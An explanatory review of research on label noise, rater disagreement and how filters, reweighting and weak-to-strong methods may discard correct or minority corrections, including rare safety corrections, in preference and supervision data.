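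Difficulty also depends on the model. In tests of Qwen 2.5 models on the smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was about 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for a 7-billion one and 81% for a 14-billion one. These models are small by current standards, and if the trend continues, much larger ones would gain little from discarding hard pairs. A filter tuned on a small model would then remove pairs that a larger one could learn from. When Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the result was slightly worse than when the larger model ranked them itself.

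Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They use a trained model to compute the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest values. Negative values rank lowest, so they first select the pairs where the model most strongly prefers the rejected answer. Across four datasets, including UltraFeedback, training on this tenth beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

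Qi and colleagues expect well-prepared data to contain few pairs with negative differences and call such pairs undesirable, but their rule keeps them. The two studies used different models for ranking and different tests, so both results can be right. Together, the results make it hard to defend the general claim that high-loss pairs are bad for training.

### What a flag establishes

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning, to five datasets for training reward models. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (39%) in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper presents this share as the estimated noise rate and reports no manual check of the flags.

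| Dataset | Source of the judgments | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A flag means only that a model confidently predicted a different label, which is weak evidence of an error where the model is unreliable. If every flagged label in SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit comments, were wrong, the dataset's labels would be barely more accurate than coin tosses.

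The high rates in HH-RLHF and SHP may also arise because these datasets record only which of two answers won. Pan and colleagues score one answer at a time, so their samples appear to be single answers rather than pairs. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one counts as rejected, and a bad answer that beat a worse one counts as chosen. A model that judges each answer alone would often contradict these labels, even if every rater had picked correctly. The other three datasets rate each answer separately, which would explain why they have so few flags.

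SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, uses this estimate to decide how much data to discard. It leaves out a share of the samples equal to the share that Cleanlab flags, which would be 39% of HH-RLHF.

SelectiveRM uses more than the loss to choose which samples to leave out. It matches each recorded label with the model's prediction for the same answer or a similar one. A match gets a higher penalty if the two answers differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method finds the set of matches with the lowest total penalty that covers the chosen share of the data, and unmatched samples have no effect on that training step. A surprising label can therefore be kept if the model predicts the same label for similar answers. A lone correction among many similar answers with the opposite label would probably be left out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that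 the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with one another than wrong ones.

### Safety scores and label noise

The same study provides some evidence that filtering can improve safety. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, used them to train language models, and had an AI judge check their answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, SelectiveRM raised the share of safe answers on three benchmarks, from 72.7% to 74.5%, from 21.7% to 26.8%, and from 65.8% to 68.4%. A Llama 2 model also improved on all three.

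But safety judgments are not rare in PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues used its ratings of how severe the harm in each answer is, so every training label was about safety. A filter that relies on agreement between similar examples has many to compare in such data. The judge also counted an answer as safe mainly if it refused the harmful request, a behaviour that thousands of examples teach. The result doesn't show what would happen to 200 safety corrections among 10,000 general comparisons.

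Common safety distinctions may not need much protection from noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters chose one of seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Before training, they replaced some of the grades with random ones and applied no filter. They then tested the model on RewardBench, where random guessing scores about 0.5.

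| Grades replaced at random | Safety | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| 25% | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| 50% | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.636 |
| 75% | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.548 |
| 100% | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.441 |

Safety scores barely fell until more than half of the grades were random. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that this is because safety preferences give a clearer signal. Replacing half of the grades reverses only about 21% of the preferences, because a random grade points the wrong way three times in seven, but that is still close to common estimates of real noise. The reasoning scores go down and then up again, so single figures in the table are probably not very precise. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset.

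At realistic noise rates, a model may therefore learn broad safety distinctions almost as well without a filter. Rare corrections are more easily lost to both noise and filters.

Protecting against noise can also lower performance more than the noise itself does. Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on a task from a public health programme in India that gives pregnant women and new mothers health advice by phone. A language model had to turn an instruction about whom to prioritize into a formula for allocating a limited number of calls. An AI judge supplied the training preferences and also scored the results. Without added noise, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the formulas in the training data, and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. When the researchers mixed in reversed preferences at a rate of 30%, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%.

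DPO-PRO did much better with noisier data, which is odd because resistance to noise should at most have kept its score from falling. This is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Results on UltraFeedback were mixed. With no added noise, DPO-PRO beat plain DPO at two of three settings according to a reward model, but lost slightly at all three according to an AI judge. At a noise rate of 60%, where most preferences are reversed, it won on both measures.

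The formulas show how caution can narrow a model's reading of an instruction. When asked to prioritize midday calls, the model trained with plain DPO rewarded calls from 10:30 to 12:30 and from 12:30 to 3:00, while the DPO-PRO model rewarded only the later slot. Kim and colleagues may be right that plain DPO's broader readings come from accidental patterns in noisy data, but the slot that DPO-PRO left out here includes noon.

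The published experiments on Selective DPO and SelectiveRM measure the models that result from filtering. They don't count how many correct safety corrections the filter kept, so these safety scores are not retention rates.

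## When is a dissenting judgment an error, and when is it a minority view?

Mistakes and minority views can look identical in preference data, but some datasets also record who made each judgment. Developers can then estimate each rater's reliability from all of that rater's judgments, whereas pair-level filters assess one surprising choice at a time. But most of these estimates measure agreement with other raters or with a model, which penalizes anyone who disagrees for a good reason. Checking whether raters give the same answer when asked again, and what their reasons are, is more informative.

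### Scoring the raters

The classic method comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who published it in 1979. It needs several raters per item but no answer key:

1. The program guesses the correct label of every item, starting from a majority vote.
2. It compares each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate how often that rater errs.
3. It guesses the labels again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates, and returns to step 2 until the numbers settle.

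In the simplest version, with two labels, the vote of a rater who is right with probability η has weight ln(η / (1 − η)). The weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so a single 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters. Weighting votes this way can beat a majority vote when careless raters outnumber careful ones, but it doesn't help a careful rater whom nobody else agrees with.

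RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adapts the idea to preference pairs. It uses the language model's own prediction in place of the other raters' votes, so it works even when each pair has only one judgment. The probability that a pick is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

where p is the model's probability for the pick and η is the rater's reliability. The rater's new reliability is the average of w over all of that rater's picks. Training then aims for a probability of w on the recorded pick, whereas DPO aims for 100%. (In practice, the program moves each rater's reliability a tenth of the way towards the new average after each batch.)

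Suppose a specialist judges ten pairs correctly. For six everyday pairs, the model gives the specialist's pick a probability of 90%. For the other four, which are medical, the model is wrong and gives the pick 10%. The specialist's estimated reliability starts at 90%, the value that worked best in the RE-PO experiments. If the model stays fixed, the estimates change as follows.

| Round | Specialist's reliability | Confidence in everyday picks | Confidence in medical picks |
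|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | 79% | 97% | 30% |
| 3 | 70% | 96% | 21% |
| Final | 62.5% | 94% | 16% |

The specialist has made no mistakes, but each medical pick now moves the model only one-sixteenth as strongly as it would under DPO. A careless rater who clicked the wrong answer on four out of ten everyday pairs would get the same reliability and the same weights, because the formula doesn't account for topic.

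A specialist who judges only medical pairs fares worse. If the model assigns a 10% probability to each of the specialist's picks, the specialist's estimated reliability falls from 90% to 50%, then 10%, then 1% over three rounds. Below 50%, the formula treats a pick as evidence for the other answer, so training moves the model away from the specialist's choice. In real training the model also changes between rounds, which would help the specialist if other data supported the same answers.

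Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates recover each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the correct ones. The example doesn't meet that condition because the model is wrong about medicine. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust incorrect labels. They also assume that each pair has one noise-free preference, so a lasting difference in values counts as an error by definition.

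The experiments show that RE-PO can find real mistakes. In one low-confidence pair, the prompt required only a category number, but the chosen answer gave the number followed by a series of invented extra problems. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct. Adding RE-PO to DPO training on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters, also raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.3% to 44.4%.

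Most of the MultiPref raters ended up with estimated reliabilities near 100%, but a minority scored much lower at every starting value. Cao and colleagues describe these raters as noisy, but a low score means only that a rater's picks often conflicted with the model's predictions, which could also happen to people with unusual expertise or values. In a separate test, the estimates closely tracked the raters' true reliability, but the researchers had created the unreliable raters by adding random errors, which lack the consistent standard behind a minority view.

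### Reducing the weight of a country's strongest disagreements

A group's shared preferences should be easier to recognize than a lone rater's. Researchers can look for shared preferences in PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with chatbots and scored the answers, and the dataset records where each person lives. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes separate reward models trained on PRISM for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

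Their method, SCPO, compares each country's picks with the scores of a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. It has two parts. A filter keeps the pairs where the global model gives the country's pick a probability below a threshold, such as 50%, because the rest teach the model little that is specific to the country. The program then gives each remaining pair the weight

min(exp((r(preferred) − r(rejected)) / β), 1)

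where r is the global model's reward and β controls how quickly the weight falls. A pair has full weight if the global model agrees with the rater or is undecided. With β at 1, the weight is 0.50 if the global model scores the rejected answer 0.7 higher, and 0.14 if it scores it 2 higher. The filter therefore selects disagreements, and the weights then favour the mildest ones.

Oh and colleagues want this because they think a strong disagreement is more likely to be noise or something undesirable. They argue that if a country's data mix real cultural preferences with mistakes, a choice is less likely to reflect a real preference the more it conflicts with the global model. They also worry that cultural alignment could entrench biased or harmful content. Their most extreme examples include an answer about cheesecake that breaks off into computer code. They want a model to learn subtle differences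 in taste while keeping widely shared values.

They tested each model on all of its country's test pairs, then on only those where the country's raters disagreed with the global model. The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project.

| Training on the country's data | All test pairs | Pairs where raters and the global model disagree |
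|---|---|---|
| None (the global model itself) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

With weighting alone, the models lost a third of what they had learned about country-specific preferences, while overall accuracy fell by only one point. Oh and colleagues don't consider this loss a failure, since they regard very high accuracy on the disagreements as a possible sign of bias. Filtering alone illustrates their concern, because it produced models that matched the raters' choices on most disagreements but did worse than chance overall.

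Filtering and weighting together outperformed ordinary training on both measures. With the agreeing pairs gone, the disagreements had more influence than in ordinary training, even at reduced weights. The gains didn't carry over to Tülu 3, a larger reward model, where the combination scored 61.4% overall, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training and 63.0% for weighting alone.

The weights also depend on how good the global model is. It agreed with the raters on only 58.6% of test pairs, little better than chance, and many of the disagreements probably reflect its own mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a Canadian asks whether it is too late to start learning Japanese. The rater preferred an answer that addressed the question to one that began in the voice of a 58-year-old user. The global model scored the second answer 6.25 higher, so the formula would give the rater's sensible choice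 a weight of 0.002.

New Zealand's results fit the same pattern. Its reward model did best with β at 4, the gentlest weighting Oh and colleagues tried. They suggest that stronger weighting may have removed useful information. They also warn that disagreement with a reward model is only a convenient stand-in for culture, and that treating a country as one group can hide the minorities within it.

### Evidence that dissent can be valid

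*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for signs that raters disagree because they apply different standards. It used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. Raters disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. On 42.6% of the 950 disputed test posts, they split only between "hateful" and "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad but disagreed about how bad.

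That share alone doesn't rule out carelessness, since three labels allow only three kinds of two-way split. HateXplain provides better evidence because its raters also highlighted the words they based their labels on. The highlights of raters who chose different labels overlapped about as much (0.59 on average, where 1 means identical) as those of raters who chose the same label (0.57). If careless reading had caused the splits, raters who disagreed should have highlighted different words. Some pairs highlighted the same words and still chose different labels.

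Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these raters draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. They acknowledge that some disagreements may be misreadings, and that they can't tell whether a difference is cultural or personal because they had three raters per post and no record of the raters' backgrounds.

Keeping the dissenting labels did little to change what models predicted. A model trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Training on the proportions of votes made no significant difference. A third model learned to predict each of 106 raters' labels separately but averaged the predictions at the end, and it matched the majority on 55% of disputed posts. All three models matched a minority label on about 30% of disputed posts. The third model was less confident in its errors than the first, though, on posts that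 split between "hateful" and "offensive" (50% compared with 71%). Recording each rater's labels therefore doesn't preserve a minority view if a later step averages the raters together.

Forcing raters to choose one answer can also make them appear to disagree when they don't. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Two people who accept both answers might pick different ones if they can choose only one. A method like RE-PO would then treat one of their choices as a mistake.

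The study asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions about local life. Three people judged three answers to each question, and each person could accept as many as they liked. In 79% of cases, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges. Choosing a single winner in those cases would discard an answer that a majority had accepted.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of questions would have passed the same test. Their written reasons are more persuasive. On a question about a village proverb, for example, two of the three judges accepted an answer that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult, although all three voted for a more practical answer. Chua and colleagues also found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely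 to accept the ones that the majority supported. The study shows that valid disagreement exists, but it had too few participants to show how common it is.

### Ratings without a settled view

Ghafouri and colleagues object that research on disagreement usually assumes each rating expresses a preference. They looked for raters who judged the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The greeting gives people little reason to hold an opinion, but the second rater may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the next.

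PRISM has too few exact repeats to show how common this is. Among 683 pairs of closely matched items, 20% of scores differed by 15 points or more, and a much larger count in the paper's appendix gives 55%. Either figure is a problem for SCPO, whose training pairs come from the same scores. One of its examples turns a Chilean rater's scores of 94 and 93 into a preference for the first answer. (Scores that people give side by side may be steadier than scores they give at different times.)

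Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 71% of people's ratings stayed within 15 points, but 17% moved by more than 30. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other, a difference nobody would want a model to learn from.

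A consistency test compares raters' answers with their own earlier answers to the same items, while RE-PO compares raters with a model. A specialist who raises the same warning every time would pass the consistency test and still get a low reliability score from RE-PO. A careless rater would probably fail both. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Consistency doesn't prove that a judgment is sound, because a rater can misread the instructions the same way every time.

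HateXplain can't settle the dispute because each rater judged each post only once. The shared highlights suggest that raters had read the same words, but they don't show that a rater would judge the post the same way a week later. The inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms also don't show that the dissenters in HateXplain lacked a settled view.

Removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority harm verdicts, but this result is also hard to interpret because the analysis used a different measure of consistency, one that may treat careful distinctions as inconsistency. The analysis sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of a person's ratings within a theme with the spread of random sets of their ratings. A rater who gives mild cases of animal cruelty 20 and graphic ones 90 can therefore look inconsistent, while one who gives them all 90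 looks consistent.

The half of the raters classified as less consistent were also more lenient. Their harm ratings averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half, so removing them made the remaining group stricter. That could correct a bias caused by careless answers, or it could remove a more permissive view. In a simulation that drew five raters at a time, 17 majority verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did.

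Age, ethnicity, politics and other traits explained little of the raters' inconsistency. Removing inconsistent raters is therefore unlikely to exclude one demographic group disproportionately, although the analysis covered only 97 people and could have missed small effects. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models.

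### When everyone shares the safety rule

Some safety judgments can survive without special treatment of dissent. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies users who want different things but share a safety rule. In one simulation, some users prefer a robot to run fast and others prefer it to stand still, but all want it to stay out of restricted areas.

Lin and Brown model each user's rewards as the user's own goals plus a large shared penalty for unsafe actions. Suppose a run has ten steps and a user's own goals are worth at most one point per step, for or against. Two runs can differ by at most 20 points on those goals, so if the penalty is above 20, every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that, in that case, a single reward model trained on unlimited pooled preferences will also score every safe run above every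 unsafe one.

A second theorem covers preferences that users don't share. If one group supplies enough of the data, the pooled reward model ranks all runs exactly as that group does. The required share ranges from half to nearly all, depending on how many other runs the group ranks between the ones in dispute. In simulations where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others, the reward model still preferred safe runs but gave too much credit to those that suited the majority. Lin and Brown avoid this with a method that infers types of user and learns separate behaviours for each, though randomly reversing preferences still made its results less safe.

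The theorem applies only when every user already prefers the safe option. It is therefore reassuring about dangers that everyone recognizes, such as obviously harmful instructions, but it doesn't help in the gallstone case, where most raters prefer the dangerous answer because they don't know it is dangerous.

### A lone alarm among five AI judges

The same problem arises when AI models replace human raters. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five language models to score 2,849 AI-generated answers to medical questions. Each model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, psychological harm and loss of privacy. The program marked an answer as critical if the median (middle) score for any kind of harm was at least 0.4, which happened for 235 answers (8%).

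An alarm therefore needs support from at least three judges. If four judges score an answer at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 and the fifth scores it at 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the answer passes. If one of the judges who gave 0.2 had also given 0.9, the answer would still pass, although the average would be 0.44.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa chose the median because AI judges have different biases and can differ widely. They cite a study that found almost no agreement between language models' absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect). With five judges, the median limits the damage from one or two unreliable ones, but for the same reason it can also filter out one or two correct alarms.

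The judges had strong individual tendencies. Gemma 3, which the paper calls a universal over-scorer, scored social harm, such as stereotyping, at 2.08 times the panel's average. If one high score were enough to mark an answer as critical, Gemma 3 would decide many of the verdicts. This is a good reason not to act automatically on every high score from a single judge, but these ratios measure only how far a judge differs from the panel, and the panel could be wrong.

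Nemotron was the most sensitive to privacy, with scores 2.33 times the panel's average, but privacy almost never decided a verdict. Nemotron may have been oversensitive, since exam-style medical questions probably pose few privacy risks, or it may have detected problems that the others missed. The median discards its high scores in either case.

The five judges were also less independent than their number might suggest. Ministral, which wrote all the answers, was also a judge, and its score was among those most often the median. Qwen2.5-Coder, the smallest judge, scored false or incomplete medical information at only 0.40 times the panel's average. When it misses a dangerous factual error, three of the other four judges have to catch the error for the median to reflect it.

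## Can a learner wrongly discount its supervisor's corrections?

A learner sometimes has no way to represent the reason for a correction. Robotics researchers have studied this problem with people who push a robot's arm to change what it is doing. If none of the goals the robot can represent explains a push, the robot can treat the push as unreliable and learn little from it. This protects the robot from learning a false lesson, but a correct push then has little effect too.

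### How a robot weighs a push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the term situational confidence for how well the robot's possible goals explain what a person does. Each goal is a set of weights on features of a movement, such as a cup's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. The weights give every movement a cost, and the robot expects people to favour inputs with a low cost:

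P(input | goal, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) sets how closely people are expected to follow the goal. When β is 0, every input is equally likely, as if people pushed at random. When β is very high, people almost always choose the input with the highest reward. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward multiplied by β.

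Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with the goal. Suppose two goals seem equally likely. Under one, a push lowers the cost by 1 compared with leaving the arm alone, and under the other it raises the cost by 1. If β is 3, seeing a push raises the probability of the first goal from 50% to 95%. If β is 0.1, the probability rises only to 52%, and if β is 0, it stays at 50%.

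The full calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so for corrections they use a shortcut based on wasted effort. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows about, then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ × (S − S*))

where S is the squared strength of the actual push, S* is that of the gentlest one, and k and λ are constants.

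Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table. One person wants the cup lower and pushes almost straight down, so S is 10 and S* is 9. Another wants to straighten a tilted cup, and the twist also lowers the arm slightly. S is again 10, but S* is 1, because a push with a squared strength of 1 would have lowered the arm just as much. By the robot's measure, the second person wasted nine times as much effort (9 rather than 1), so β is one-ninth as large.

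The robot then converts β into a probability that its features can explain the push. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this conversion with corrections from 12 people whose aims they knew. The robot multiplies the usual change to its weights by a factor between 0 and 1, set by this probability, so the method is a form of robust reweighting.

In an example with a tilted cup, a robot with a fixed β wrongly changed its weight on height, and its path began to oscillate. A robot that estimated β mostly avoided this, but it didn't learn to keep the cup upright either, because it had no feature for the cup's angle.

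### What the user study found

Twelve other people then corrected a real robot arm in four tasks. In two, the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task but not the other. Every participant tried both a fixed and an estimated β without knowing how the two methods worked.

When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its movements significantly closer to the intended ones and made its weights fluctuate less. When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, so the protection did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β. However, they rated the two methods about the same on whether the robot did the task as they wanted and understood how they wanted it done. This is plausible because estimating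 β keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it the feature it lacks, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small difference.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low, an assistive robot could dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on, while a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask. For future work, they propose switching to a larger set of goals whenever β is low for every current goal. This would need more data and computation, but it would give the robot a chance to learn what the person meant.

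Low confidence can also come from a wrong assumption about how people behave, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a missing goal. In one test, people showed the robot how to keep a cup close to the table. By the robot's formula, the best demonstration lowers the cup immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise. One demonstration left the goal uncertain and all 12 together identified it, but a rare correction may have no others to support it.

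The robot can also be confident and wrong. It had no feature for people's bodies, and when people moved the cup away from themselves, some of their paths also avoided a laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with larger sets of goals, because some goal will often fit a single correction by chance. A larger set therefore helps only if people also provide more varied corrections.

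### When the learner is stronger than its supervisor

A learner that knows more than its supervisor has good reason to discount some corrections. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this situation as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels.

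"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's score and the score of a student trained on correct labels is recovered by training the student on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels would score 90%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap. On 22 language tasks, ordinary training recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. On preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it recovered only about 10%.

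Part of the problem is that students copy their supervisors' mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes students as inheriting the mistakes they can represent and possibly filtering out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the most useful one. Students would presumably also lose correct lessons that they can't represent, as with the robot and the tilted cup.

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own answer. For a yes-or-no question, the training target is

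(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 10%. The student's answer rounds to 0, so once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%. Even a supervisor label of 100% would raise the target to only 25%. As long as the cutoff for rounding stays near 50%, the supervisor's label can't reverse the student's answer on this example by itself. DivideMix also mixes labels with predictions, but it first estimates whether each label is wrong, while the confidence loss uses the same α for every example.

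With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. This is good evidence that the method mostly discounts wrong labels. But most of a weak supervisor's correct labels are probably easy for the student too, so agreement on them is weak evidence about how the method treats rare corrections.

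The tests also had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and the program set the rounding cutoff so that half of each batch counted as "yes". Simpler confidence losses gave poor results when the classes were highly unequal or when the researchers left out this balancing step. If only 2% of a dataset's answers were dangerous, counting half of them as dangerous would wrongly label many safe answers. Burns and colleagues say that when classes are unequal, the cutoff should come from the supervisor's predictions, but these may be unreliable for rare dangers.

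Later results with the confidence loss are mixed. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight benefit on data about harmless answers, using an α of only 0.2. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained a student with 14 billion parameters to answer questions about short passages, with GPT-2, a much smaller model, as its supervisor. The student reached 65.9% accuracy with ordinary training and 62.2% with the confidence loss, which was lower than GPT-2's own 64.9%.

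Training on the student's own answers can also dilute what only the supervisor can teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used a stand-in for the confidence loss, training GPT-4o-mini on two answers to each question, one from a weak teacher and one of its own. This improved accuracy, but the student picked up less of the teacher's style. A safety rule that the student doesn't already follow could be diluted in the same way.

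### Choosing which labels to use

Newer methods choose between labels instead of mixing every label with the student's answer. One approach is to check whether the supervisor agrees with itself. In Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, the procedure for mathematics problems is:

1. The weak model answers each problem ten times, and the program takes the most common answer.
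2. If that answer is common enough, the problem joins the training set. The strong model trains on this set.
3. The trained model answers the discarded problems several times, and the program again keeps only consistent answers.
4. The original strong model trains on both sets together.

Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but past a point the student got worse. The average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Counting and probability fell from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%, so a problem on that topic was 40% as likely to be kept as the average problem. These figures include problems with wrong answers, so they aren't retention rates, but they show that filtering removed a minor topic faster than the rest.

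Reusing the discarded problems brought the mix of topics and difficulty close to the original. It also improved accuracy on school-level problems by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on how strict the first filter was. Adding the new answers without checking their consistency never helped.

Reuse restores the problems without the supervisor's answers. Suppose the weak supervisor gives the right answer four times out of ten, and the strong student gives the same wrong answer every time. The program will discard the right answer and train on the wrong one. But if the supervisor is right every time, the program keeps its label even if the student disagrees, because the first filter doesn't use the student's answer.

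In selective weak-to-strong training, Lang and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that the strong model can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the strong model's own answer replaces the supervisor's label. Otherwise, training uses the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

This rule ignores how reliable the supervisor is. Suppose the classifier correctly estimates an 80% chance that the student is right on a yes-or-no question, and the supervisor is right 84% of the time. If their errors are independent, the supervisor is right in 57% of disagreements, so replacing the supervisor's label would introduce more errors than it fixes. When the student's chance of being right is 99%, the supervisor is right in only 5% of disagreements. The risk of discarding a correct label is therefore greatest near the threshold.

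The classifier may also be wrong about which questions the student can answer. Lang and colleagues trained it on science questions and tested how often it ranked a question the student could answer above one the student couldn't. It did so 89% of the time on another set of science questions, but only 48% on school mathematics, slightly worse than chance. They conclude that the classifier generalizes to some degree across tasks and difficulties, but given the mathematics result, it is a poor basis for overriding a supervisor on unfamiliar questions.

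A trust function instead predicts whether the supervisor's label is correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict this from the weak supervisor's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The network learns from a dataset with known answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on new questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring labels. The method works well on new datasets in the same format but less well when the format changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

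The table compares students trained with and without selection. For trust functions, the student without selection was trained on a random sample of weak labels as large as the selected set. The last column shows results for training on the same number of correct labels. The last figure for Shi and colleagues follows from their other results.

| Method | Test and student | Without selection | With selection | Correct labels |
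|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency filter with reuse | School mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 75.2% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Selective training, 1.8B supervisor | Science questions, Qwen 14B | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Trust function | General knowledge, OLMo 2 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Trust function | Competition mathematics, Qwen3 8B, 1.7B supervisor | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Trust function | Chess puzzles, Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
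| Trust function | Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Selection helped in every row and sometimes beat training on correct labels. In chess, this was partly because the answer key was incomplete. The trust function gave high scores to some moves the key marked wrong, and a chess engine often rated those moves above the official answers. When the researchers replaced them with the official answers, the Qwen3 student's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. A trust function can therefore keep a good judgment even when it contradicts the answer key.

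### Easier examples and average scores

Trust functions favour easier examples. The chess puzzles they selected had lower difficulty ratings on average than a random sample. To separate this effect from that of cleaner labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew another random sample with the same distribution of ratings as the selected puzzles. Training on this sample helped the students with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but the 14-billion-parameter student scored 35.9%, compared with 38.1% after training on the ordinary random sample. Its gain from the trust function therefore didn't come from the easier puzzles, which may even have lowered its score.

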